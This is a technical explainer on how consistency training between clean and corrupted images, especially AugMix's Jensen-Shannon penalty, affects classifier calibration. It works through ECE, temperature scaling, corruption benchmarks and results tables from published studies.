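# Consistency training between clean and corrupted inputs, and what it does for calibration

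## Calibration, corrupted inputs and the divergence penalty

Consistency training trains a neural network to give the same prediction for an input and for altered copies of it. The network processes, for example, a photograph and a noisy copy, or a sentence and a paraphrase. The training loss combines the ordinary loss, which rewards right answers, with a penalty that grows with the distance between the two predictions. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) proposed an early version for images, and later researchers applied the idea to text classifiers and large language models.

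The usual motive for consistency training is robustness. Zheng and colleagues show two neighbouring video frames that a person cannot tell apart, yet a state-of-the-art classifier gave "fox" a probability of 27% in one and 63% in the other. A network trained for consistency should give both frames roughly the same probability. A separate question is whether penalizing disagreement also makes a model's probabilities match how often it is right, particularly on inputs in worse condition than its training data.

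### Confidence, calibration and how to measure them

A classifier computes one score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it ranks first. A model is calibrated when confidence agrees with accuracy, so that of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

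P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. This condition concerns the top-ranked class only. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes stricter versions that cover the probability of every class, and notes that the top-class version is the most common.

No finite test set can check the condition at every value of p, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the mean confidence of each bin with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

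ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Take 100 invented predictions in three bins.

| Confidence range | Answers | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 13 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | +0.05 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.065, or 6.5%. The RMS calibration error gives large gaps more weight because it squares the gaps, averages them with the same weights and takes the square root, which gives 0.069 here. If all the miscalibration were in the lowest bin as a single gap of 0.325, with the other two bins exact, the ECE would still be 0.065 but the RMS calibration error would be 0.145. A cruder measure, used later, is overall mean confidence minus overall accuracy, here 0.835 − 0.79 = 0.045. Its sign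 distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, but it is smaller than the ECE here because the underconfident bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the others.

Measured ECE depends on how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AUGMIX*, sort predictions by confidence and put 100 in each bin. Lane lists other problems with ECE: sparsely filled bins give noisy estimates, a tiny change in one confidence can move a prediction into a different bin, and for a model of fixed quality the measured ECE shrinks as the test set grows. So an ECE of 4% in one paper and 5% in another is weak evidence about which model is better calibrated. Comparisons within one paper, with the same test set and the same bins, are more reliable.

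ECE also has a trivial optimum. Lane points out that if 60% of the examples belong to one class, a model that ignores its input and always predicts that class with 60% confidence gets a perfect score. Proper scoring rules avoid this because they reach their best expected value only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Two widely used ones are negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score. NLL is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class, averaged over the test set, and is the same quantity as the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers train on. The Brier score is the squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere (some authors divide it by the number of classes). For a prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the NLL is 0.105 and the undivided Brier score is 0.015 if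 the first class is the true one. If the second class is true, they are 3.00 and 1.715. NLL has no upper limit, and a single prediction that gives the true class zero probability makes the average infinite. Lane warns that a few wrong labels in the test data can therefore distort it badly.

A drawback of proper scores is that they mix calibration with accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues show that the Brier score on the top-ranked answer, counted as right or wrong, equals the squared RMS calibration error plus a "refinement" term, the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over confidence levels. In the table above, if every answer has exactly its bin's mean confidence, miscalibration contributes 0.005 to the score and refinement contributes 0.154. A new training method that makes this model more accurate would improve its Brier score even if its calibration got slightly worse, so ECE or RMS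 calibration error is needed as well, despite the faults of both.

### Temperature scaling as the cheap alternative

Guo and colleagues brought the subject to wide attention by showing that accurate modern networks were badly overconfident. A 110-layer ResNet, a standard type of image network, had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Part of their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its cross-entropy loss further only by raising its confidence. Late in training on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL, which reflects the quality of the predicted probabilities, got worse. But Lane cites later work by Minderer and colleagues in which recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

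Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained model's logits by one number T, the temperature, chosen to give the lowest NLL on held-out data. Fitting T takes a fraction of a second. The probabilities move closer together if T is above 1 and further apart if it is below 1. For example, with two classes whose logits differ by 3, the confidence is 0.95. Setting T = 2 reduces the difference to 1.5 and the confidence to 0.82. Scaling never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-100, it cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. On ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs in 1,000 classes, it cut the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.48% to 1.86%.

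*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising a classifier's temperature always makes its predictions more uncertain, as measured by entropy (how spread out a distribution is). It also proves that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the logits that never changes the predicted class. Fitting the temperature T is a convex problem in 1/T, with one best solution as long as the model makes at least one mistake on the held-out data. If it makes none, which can happen when the held-out set is too small, the best temperature is zero, and the model becomes completely certain of every prediction.

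Temperature scaling is the baseline for judging what consistency training adds to calibration. If a penalty during training only raises or lowers a model's confidence overall, dividing the logits by a constant after training would have done the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling in its comparisons for a related reason, which is to remove differences in overall confidence that can hide other differences between models.

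Guo and colleagues assume, however, that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested temperature scaling when the distributions differ. They fitted the temperature on clean data and then measured ECE on images with 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, temperature scaling gave low ECE at small intensities. The ECE rose markedly as the distortion grew, but it was still lower than that of the uncorrected network. On a dataset of online advertisements, where the shift replaced categorical features with random ones, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than the uncorrected model. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best in most of the tests. Ovadia and colleagues also conclude that better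 calibration on ordinary test data does not usually lead to better calibration under shift. A training-time method could therefore offer something on damaged inputs that temperature scaling does not.

### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption is a change to the input at test time, such as noise, blur or typing errors, that leaves the right answer unchanged. For images, the standard tests come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs for 15 corruption types in four groups:

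- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type has five severities, which makes 75 corruptions. ImageNet-C applies them to the ImageNet validation images. CIFAR-10-C applies them to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and so contains 750,000 corrupted images. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues report that modern models have an error rate of 22% on ordinary ImageNet test images and 64% on ImageNet-C.

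The CIFAR-10-C benchmark measures a model's average performance over a set of corruptions, whereas in work on adversarial examples an attacker searches for the small change that most harms a particular classifier. A model can therefore do well on CIFAR-10-C and still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to keep the 15 corruptions out of training because networks readily learn the specific distortions they train on. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning on one type of blur did not generalize to other blurs. The benchmark is meant to test how a model handles corruptions it has not seen, which it cannot do if the model trained on them. Their rule permits other distortions in training, such as uniform noise, along with ordinary cropping and mirroring. They also supply one extra corruption per group for tuning, which is why, as *A Survey on the Robustness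 of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) notes, CIFAR-C contains 19 corruptions while most papers report 15. Methods that train on Gaussian noise arguably break the rule, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15.

Results also depend on how a paper summarizes the severities. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues average over all five. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tests only at the highest, which makes the same model look worse. ImageNet-C also has its own measure, the mean corruption error (mCE), which adds up a model's errors over the five severities of a corruption, divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network, and averages over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 76.7 for a 50-layer ResNet. A model can lower its mCE by being more accurate on all images, including clean ones, so they also define a relative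 version that first subtracts the clean error. By that measure, robustness had hardly improved from AlexNet to ResNet.

It is unclear how well the 15 corruption types represent the real world. According to the survey, they do not cover all real variation. The survey also describes a complementary benchmark of ten corruptions chosen to look as different as possible from the original ones.

### The loss and its divergences

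Write p for the model's prediction on a clean input x, and q for its prediction on an altered copy x′. An alteration that researchers make on purpose during training, in the expectation that it preserves the right answer, is an augmentation. The general form of the consistency loss is

L = cross-entropy(p, y) + λ · D(p, q),

where y is the true label, D a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and λ a number that sets the strength of the penalty. The second part is the consistency term.

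Ordinary data augmentation instead gives the altered copy the label of the original and trains on it as one more example. When Zheng and colleagues trained an image-ranking network directly on copies with Gaussian noise, its ranking score fell from 7,312 to 6,300 at moderate noise and to 5,065 at strong noise, because the network no longer fitted the task well. They therefore kept the task loss on clean images and used the noisy copies only in the consistency term. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (2019) likewise describes consistency training as a way to separate solving the task from stabilizing the predictions. Many later methods combine a consistency term with new augmentations. The fair baseline for these is a model with the same augmentations and λ set to zero, because a comparison with a model without the augmentations can't show whether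 they or the consistency term caused any difference.

The most common choice for D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k · ln(p_k / q_k), summed over the classes k.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is not symmetric. If the clean prediction is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the corrupted one is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), KL(clean ‖ corrupted) is about 0.370 nats and KL(corrupted ‖ clean) is about 0.521. The second is higher because the corrupted prediction puts half its probability on two classes that have only 0.05 each in the clean prediction, and KL increases sharply when the first distribution puts probability where the second has little. KL has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to a class that has positive probability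 in the first.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both properties. Take the mean of the distributions, M = (p + q)/2, and average the KL divergences from each to the mean:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ M) + ½ KL(q ‖ M).

For the example, M is (0.70, 0.175, 0.125) and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.103 nats. Swapping p and q doesn't change the value, which never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693) for two distributions. This bound matters most for badly damaged copies. If there are three classes, and the clean prediction puts 98% on one and the corrupted prediction puts 98% on another, with each prediction putting 1% on each of its other two classes, KL is 4.45 nats and Jensen-Shannon is only 0.63. AugMix, an augmentation method for images, uses the three-way version, with one clean image and two altered copies.

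Zheng and colleagues say they use the KL divergence for classification, but the formula they print, −Σ p_k ln q_k, is a cross-entropy, which equals KL(p ‖ q) plus the entropy of p. For the example above, that is 0.37 + 0.39 = 0.76. If p is a fixed target, meaning that no gradient flows through it during training, its entropy is constant and has no effect on training. If gradients flow through both predictions, however, the network can lower the loss by making its clean predictions more certain, even when clean and noisy predictions already agree perfectly. So the losses in two papers that both report "a KL consistency term" may affect confidence differently.

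### Why agreement is not calibration

The consistency term doesn't use labels. It is zero whenever the model predicts the same probabilities for the clean and corrupted images, even if it gives 95% to the wrong class on both. A model that ignores its input therefore has a consistency term of zero on every image. Only the cross-entropy term depends on which answers are right.

Consistency and calibration sound similar enough that people have tried to combine them. Lane describes a proposal by Tao and colleagues under which a model's confidence should equal the share of slightly perturbed copies of an input on which it keeps its top answer. This property is coherent and may well be a useful signal, but a model that gives the same wrong answer on every copy satisfies it by being 100% confident.

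What the penalty can do for calibration on corrupted inputs becomes clearer with a little bookkeeping. Let overconfidence be mean confidence minus accuracy. Then

overconfidence on corrupted inputs = overconfidence on clean inputs + fall in accuracy − fall in confidence,

where both falls run from clean to corrupted. This is an identity and holds for any model. (It concerns the signed average gap. The ECE can only be as large or larger, because gaps of opposite sign do not cancel in it.)

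Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.94 on clean inputs, so it is overconfident by 0.01, and consistency training keeps its confidence at exactly 0.95 under corruption. If accuracy falls to 0.75, the corrupted gap is 0.01 + 0.19 − 0 = 0.20. If accuracy falls only to 0.90, the gap is 0.01 + 0.04 − 0 = 0.05. Confidence is the same in both cases, so the difference between the gaps comes entirely from accuracy.

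Suppose a model trained without any penalty also falls to an accuracy of 0.75, but its confidence drops to 0.80. Its gap is 0.01 + 0.19 − 0.15 = 0.05, as small as the robust model's. Holding its confidence at 0.95 without improving its accuracy would quadruple the gap. Ovadia and colleagues describe the ideal behaviour under shift as a loss of accuracy accompanied by a rise in uncertainty. A consistency term, taken literally, works against that rise because it penalizes any change in the prediction. Keeping the prediction fixed is appropriate only when the network can still recognize the object after corruption.

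The penalty therefore helps mainly by protecting accuracy, which it can do because a low divergence limits how often the top-ranked class changes. A right answer turns wrong under corruption only if the top class changes, so accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of inputs on which that happens. If the clean prediction gives 0.95 to one class, any corrupted prediction that ranks another class first has a KL(clean ‖ corrupted) of at least 0.49 nats. So if the divergence averages 0.01 nats over inputs with a clean confidence of 0.95 or more, the top class can have changed on at most about 2% of them. This bound applies only to the copies on which the divergence is that low. Training lowers the divergence on the augmentations in the training set, but the rules exclude the benchmark's corruptions from that set, so experiments are needed to show whether the agreement carries over to them.

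The same identity explains the limits of temperature scaling. A temperature fitted on clean data brings overconfidence on clean inputs close to zero, but it cannot change the fall in accuracy on corrupted inputs because it never changes the model's answers.

### Lowering the penalty by changing confidence alone

A falling consistency term might mean that the network has learned features that are robust to noise, as intended. But the network can also lower the term without learning such features.

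In a two-class example, the logit is the difference between the two class scores, so a positive logit favours the first class. The clean input has a logit of 3 and the corrupted copy a logit of 1, giving first-class probabilities of 0.953 and 0.731. The penalty is half the sum of the two KL divergences between these predictions, the symmetric form that appears in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*. With two classes, it equals half the difference in probability times the difference in logits. The following figures are calculated from that formula, not measured in an experiment.

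| Change | Clean logit | Corrupted logit | Clean confidence | Corrupted confidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.22 |
| Add 3 to both | 6 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.016 |
| Halve both | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.098 |

Adding 3 to both logits cuts the penalty by more than nine tenths. The corruption still moves the logit by 2, and the probabilities agree better only because both are now near 1, where the softmax is flat. Halving both logits, which is temperature scaling with T = 2, cuts the penalty by more than half, but it doesn't make the network more robust to corruption either. If the model is overconfident, adding 3 makes its calibration worse and halving makes it better. A researcher who watches only the penalty cannot tell the two changes apart.

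Whether training raises or lowers confidence depends on the cross-entropy. If the first class is the true one, the cross-entropy on the clean input is 0.049 at a logit of 3, 0.002 at 6 and 0.201 at 1.5. More confidence lowers both parts of the loss. Lowering the logit from 3 to 1.5 reduces the penalty by 0.124 but raises the cross-entropy by 0.153, so it reduces the total loss only if λ is above about 1.2. If the network has the answer wrong, the cross-entropy is 3.05 at a logit of 3, 6.00 at 6 and 1.70 at 1.5, and less confidence lowers both parts of the loss. This is only a sketch, because real networks share their weights across all inputs and cannot set logits one by one. Still, a large network gets almost all its training examples right by the end, and for those it is easier to reduce the loss by raising confidence unless λ is large. Some methods raise confidence further by sharpening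 the target, which means making the clean prediction more confident before the network learns to match it.

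## AugMix and the Jensen-Shannon term on corrupted images

AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, combines a consistency term with a wide variety of random augmentations. Across four networks, the average RMS calibration error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 23.0% with standard training to 8.5% with AugMix. The augmentations account for most of the gain in accuracy, but it is unclear how much the consistency term contributed to the drop in calibration error, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure calibration without it.

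### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix produces each altered copy of a training image in three steps:

1. It runs the image through three separate chains. Each chain applies one, two or three randomly chosen operations in succession, for example a rotation and then a shear. The strength of an operation is random too, so a rotation might be 2° or −15°.
2. It averages the three resulting images pixel by pixel. The weights are random and add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal 1, which makes every combination of weights equally likely.
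3. It blends this average with the original image: x_augmix = m · x_orig + (1 − m) · x_aug. The share m comes from a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

If the chain weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and m is 0.4, the copy is 40% original image, 30% output from the first chain, 18% from the second and 12% from the third.

Long chains of operations give variety but soon make an image unrecognizable. Averaging several short chains and adding back part of the original keeps most of the variety while leaving the object visible. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that swapping a bird's colours can change the image's correct class. The number of chains may matter less than the blending. In *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) got consistently higher accuracy with one chain than with three.

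The operations come from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the augmentations with the best validation accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of the image) because these may overlap with the benchmark's corruptions, and they used no noise or blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich's reason for keeping the test corruptions out of training also applies to calibration, because a network can be confident and right on a distortion it was trained on but badly overconfident on a new one.

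*Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (Amerehi and Healy, 2024) lists AugMix's nine remaining operations: rotation, shear and translation along both axes, and four changes of pixel intensity (solarize, equalize, autocontrast and posterize). Amerehi and Healy doubt that these are completely separate from the test corruptions, citing earlier findings that posterize, which reduces the number of colour levels, resembles JPEG compression, and that shear and translation resemble blur. AugMix's averaging probably strengthens the resemblance to blur, because averaging an image with shifted copies of itself crudely blurs it.

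The ImageNet-C results suggest that the resemblance between AugMix's operations and the test corruptions explains only part of the gain. With AlexNet's error set to 100, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's error from 84 to 66 on motion blur and from 80 to 69 on JPEG compression. It also lowered the error on Gaussian noise from 79 to 65, although none of its nine operations looks much like noise.

### The three-way penalty

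For every training image, AugMix makes two copies with independent random choices. The network predicts on the original and both copies, and the loss is

L = cross-entropy(p_orig, y) + λ · JS(p_orig, p_1, p_2).

In the original implementation, λ is 12. Only the clean image enters the cross-entropy, so the copies affect training only through the penalty. The loss as printed has no fixed target, so the network can reduce disagreement by changing its prediction for the clean image as well as its predictions for the two copies.

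If the clean prediction is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the copies give (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), their mean, M, is about (0.73, 0.15, 0.12). The three KL divergences from M are 0.087, 0.014 and 0.124 nats, which average 0.075. Multiplying this average by the weight of 12 gives a penalty of 0.90, while the cross-entropy is 0.105 if the first class is the true one. At this weight, moderate disagreement on an image that the network already classifies correctly adds far more to the loss than the cross-entropy does.

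Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.30 nats for CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for ImageNet. A tighter limit of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, holds for any number of classes. M is the average of the three predictions, so a class's probability in any one prediction is at most three times its probability in M, and each KL divergence from M is at most ln 3. The penalty on one image is therefore at most 12 × 1.10 = 13.2, even if the augmentations have destroyed the image.

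Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the divergence with only one altered copy, which worked less well than two. Adding a third brought only a marginal gain.

The formula doesn't determine whether this loss makes a network more or less confident, so that has to be measured on real networks. In the earlier two-class example, with a clean logit of 3 and both copies now at 1, the calculated total loss is 0.55, of which the penalty is 0.50. Adding 3 to every logit cuts the total to 0.04 and makes the network more confident. Halving every logit cuts it to 0.45 and makes the network less confident. A λ of 12 is large enough that lowering confidence can reduce the loss even on a correctly classified image, although raising confidence reduces it more in this example.

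### Calibration on CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four kinds of network: an all-convolutional network, a DenseNet, a Wide ResNet and a ResNeXt. They compared AugMix with standard training (random flips and crops) and with five other methods. These include CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another; Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels, with the same weights for both; adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network; and AutoAugment, without the operations that overlap with the test set. All figures are percentages averaged over the four networks.

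| Method | Clean error | Corrupted error | Clean RMS calibration error | Corrupted RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 29.0 | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 | 4.7 | 22.5 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 4.2 | 19.6 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0 | 26.0 | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

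AugMix has the lowest calibration error in both columns. On corrupted images, the Wide ResNet's calibration error fell from 27.6% to 8.7% and the all-convolutional network's from 21.2% to 5.2%. The ResNeXt, which was the best calibrated to begin with, improved least, from 16.4% to 8.3%.

Compared with standard training, Mixup and adversarial training also roughly halve the calibration error on corrupted images, but they about double it on clean ones. Adversarial training lowers the error rate on corrupted images by only 1.8 points, so its calibration there must improve mainly because the network is less confident. Mixup improves accuracy somewhat, but its averaged labels also train the network to be less confident, and a network that is underconfident on clean images can lose a good deal of accuracy before it becomes overconfident. Raising the temperature of a standard network would have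 a similar effect, improving calibration on corrupted images but worsening it on clean ones.

AugMix improves both, so a general reduction in confidence is not a good explanation of its results. Hendrycks and colleagues did not include a temperature-scaled standard network, which would have made the comparison stronger.

The ResNeXt results show the role of accuracy most clearly. On clean images, the network has the same calibration error (3.0%) with standard training and AugMix, and nearly the same error rate (4.3% and 4.2%). Under corruption, the error rate rises to 27.5% with standard training and 10.9% with AugMix, so accuracy falls by 23.2 and 6.7 points. By the identity for the corrupted gap, if neither network's confidence changed and both started with the same clean gap, overconfidence would be 16.5 points lower with AugMix than with standard training.

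The measured difference in RMS calibration error is only 8.1 points, partly because the standard network loses some confidence under corruption. RMS calibration error is an upper limit on the size of the average signed gap between confidence and accuracy, so the standard network is overconfident by at most 16.4 points on corrupted images and underconfident by at most 3.0 points on clean ones. Since its accuracy falls by 23.2 points, its average confidence must fall by at least 3.8 points. This reduces its overconfidence, but the network remains badly calibrated because its accuracy falls much further.

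### Agreement and confidence as images get worse

CIFAR-10-P, a companion benchmark of short videos in which a perturbation gradually changes, tests fairly directly whether agreement carries over to corruptions the network has never seen. Hendrycks and colleagues measured how often a network's top answer changes between neighbouring frames. AugMix lowered the average rate from 4.3% to 1.6%. On ImageNet-P, where the rate is again relative to AlexNet's, AugMix lowered it from 57.2% to 37.4%. Some ImageNet-P perturbations, such as rotation and translation, are also AugMix operations, but the rate also fell for perturbations that are not, from 66% to 38% for snow and from 62% to 30% for motion blur.

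The higher accuracy on unseen corruptions also shows that the network did more than flatten its probabilities or push them towards 1, since neither would change its answers. Another experiment gives some idea of what it learned. Hendrycks and colleagues added regular wave patterns of different frequencies to the CIFAR-10 test images, one pattern at a time. Fine patterns pushed the standard network's error above 80%. The AugMix network was far more robust to medium and fine patterns and remained robust to coarse ones.

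For ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, AugMix reduced the mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4 and the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The AugMix paper also plots calibration from clean images up to the highest severity of ImageNet-C, but doesn't print the values. With ensembles and AugMix, RMS calibration error stays nearly level even as classification error rises. The paper comments on the two together, however, and Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles alone improve calibration under shift.

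If accuracy falls and the calibration error hardly changes, confidence must be falling by a similar amount. Taken literally, the consistency term would work against this fall. Confidence plausibly falls anyway because the penalty applies only to the blended copies used in training, which usually remain recognizable. The loss does not require the network to stay confident on images with severe snow or blur.

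### What the divergence term earns

In their ablation, Hendrycks and colleagues removed parts of AugMix and measured a Wide ResNet's percentage error on corrupted images. "Random chains" are random AutoAugment operations without mixing.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| Random chains | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random chains and divergence term | 14.7 | 40.8 |
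| Mixing, no divergence term | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixing and divergence term (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

AugMix improves accuracy over standard training by 15.7 points on CIFAR-10-C. Mixing alone accounts for 13.8 of those points (88%), and the Jensen-Shannon term adds the other 1.9. On CIFAR-100-C, the term accounts for a larger share, 3.9 of 17.4 points (22%). Without mixing, the term still improves accuracy by 2.3 and 2.8 points on the two datasets. On both, a network trained with mixing alone is much closer in accuracy to AugMix than to standard training.

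In the printed loss, the cross-entropy applies only to the clean image, so setting the Jensen-Shannon weight λ to zero would remove the mixed copies from training altogether. The version without the term must therefore train on mixed images as labelled examples. Unlike full AugMix, it has no penalty for disagreement, and it pushes the network towards full confidence in the label even on a badly distorted copy.

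Qin and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100 with five kinds of transformation, gradually allowing stronger distortions. With ordinary labels, accuracy on clean images dropped significantly as the distortions grew. Their alternative, AutoLabel, lowers the label's confidence according to the distortion. After each pass through the training data, it applies the same augmentation to validation images and compares the network's confidence with its accuracy. It then changes the probability that the training label gives to the true class by an amount proportional to the ECE, lowering it if the network is overconfident and raising it if the network is underconfident. The resulting networks were more accurate and had a lower ECE on both clean and corrupted images, and these gains grew with stronger distortions. Qin and colleagues report that AutoLabel also improves the calibration of AugMix.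 In that case, they measure distortion by the number of operations and the share of the original image in the blend.

The divergence term may improve calibration in a way that error rates would not show. It trains the network to make the same prediction on a distorted copy as on the clean image, but if both predictions are uncertain, it does not force the network to be confident about the copy. However, the ablation reports only error, not calibration.

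The nearest substitute is *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (Stickland and Murray, 2020), which uses AugMix's mixing but omits the Jensen-Shannon divergence because it complicates training and multiplies the batch size. Its single ResNeXt has the same architecture as the one in the original study.

| ResNeXt on CIFAR-10-C | Error | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, Stickland and Murray | 26.5 | 15.4 |
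| Mixing without the term, Stickland and Murray | 13.2 | 7.1 |
| Standard, Hendrycks and colleagues | 27.5 | 16.4 |
| AugMix with the term, Hendrycks and colleagues | 10.9 | 8.3 |

Calibration error fell by 54% without the Jensen-Shannon term and by 49% with it. On this evidence, mixing alone is enough to produce the whole improvement. However, Stickland and Murray used 15 bins, which hold about 670 predictions each for a test set of 10,000 images, while Hendrycks and colleagues put 100 predictions in each bin. In a bin of 100 predictions with a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 3 points, so even a perfectly calibrated network would show an RMS error of around 3%. With 670 predictions per bin, it would show about 1%. This difference could easily hide a small benefit from the term.

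Stickland and Murray also report ECE, which can be used to estimate the change in confidence. Their standard network had an ECE of 1.25% on clean validation images and 13.5% on corrupted ones, while the mixing network had 1.44% and 5.36%. If all of this error is overconfidence, the standard network's confidence fell by about 10 points under corruption while its accuracy fell by 22, and the mixing network's confidence fell by about 5 points while its accuracy fell by 9. The mixing network's confidence fell less, but it was still better calibrated on corrupted images because it kept much more of its accuracy.

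The same method helped less on CIFAR-100. Mixing lowered the ECE on corrupted images from 19.9% to 15.7% but raised it on clean images from 6.88% to 8.22%.

### Cost, and a rival without the term

Kim, Choo and Song (2020) note in *Puzzle Mix* that the divergence term triples the number of network evaluations, because it requires predictions on three images instead of one. They show that using AugMix images in another way can give better accuracy. Puzzle Mix is a form of mixup that uses the network's gradients to find the regions of two images that matter most to the classification, then assembles a new image that keeps as many of those regions visible as possible. The new image's label is a weighted average of the two original labels. Finding the important regions takes one extra evaluation, compared with two for AugMix.

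Kim and colleagues trained a large Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, applying their method to pairs of AugMix images without a divergence term. They tested it on 19 corruption types.

| Training | Clean error (%) | Corrupted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.14 | 49.08 |
| AugMix with the term | 20.45 | 32.22 |
| Puzzle Mix | 15.95 | 42.46 |
| Puzzle Mix on AugMix images | 16.50 | 29.91 |

Combining Puzzle Mix with AugMix images gives an error rate 3.95 points lower than AugMix on clean images and 2.31 points lower on corrupted ones. Plain Puzzle Mix is much worse than AugMix under corruption, so the AugMix images are again responsible for most of the robustness. For someone who cares mainly about accuracy, this is a fairly strong case against spending extra computation on the Jensen-Shannon term. That case may not hold for calibration, because the table contains only error rates and averaged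 labels made ordinary mixup poorly calibrated on clean CIFAR-10.

Kim and colleagues' other results also show that AugMix does not always preserve clean accuracy. With a smaller residual network, AugMix raised the clean error from 23.67% to 24.69% on CIFAR-100 and from 42.77% to 44.03% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. On full ImageNet, it lowered the error from 24.31% to 23.25%.

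### Later measurements of single networks

Later figures for clean images are less favourable than the original ones. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) gives the ECE, before and after temperature scaling, of a 50-layer ResNet trained with AugMix.

| Clean test images | ECE (%) | ECE after temperature scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.93 | 2.49 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2.64 | 2.10 |

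An ECE of 10.93% is far from good calibration, and temperature scaling, which fits one number after training, removes more than three quarters of it. A 101-layer ResNet showed almost the same pattern. AugMix therefore does not replace temperature scaling on clean images, at least on CIFAR-100. Its distinctive contribution must be on corrupted images, where a fixed temperature cannot restore lost accuracy.

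Higher accuracy on corrupted images doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports an ECE of 20.76% on CIFAR-10-C for NoisyMix, a mixup-based method. Adding distributionally robust optimization, which trains for the worst case among data distributions close to the training set, reduced the ECE to 7.77% and changed accuracy by only 0.25 points. On CIFAR-100-C, the ECE fell from 21.88% to 12.95%, again with almost no change in accuracy. Because accuracy barely changed, these reductions came almost entirely from changes in the networks' confidence.

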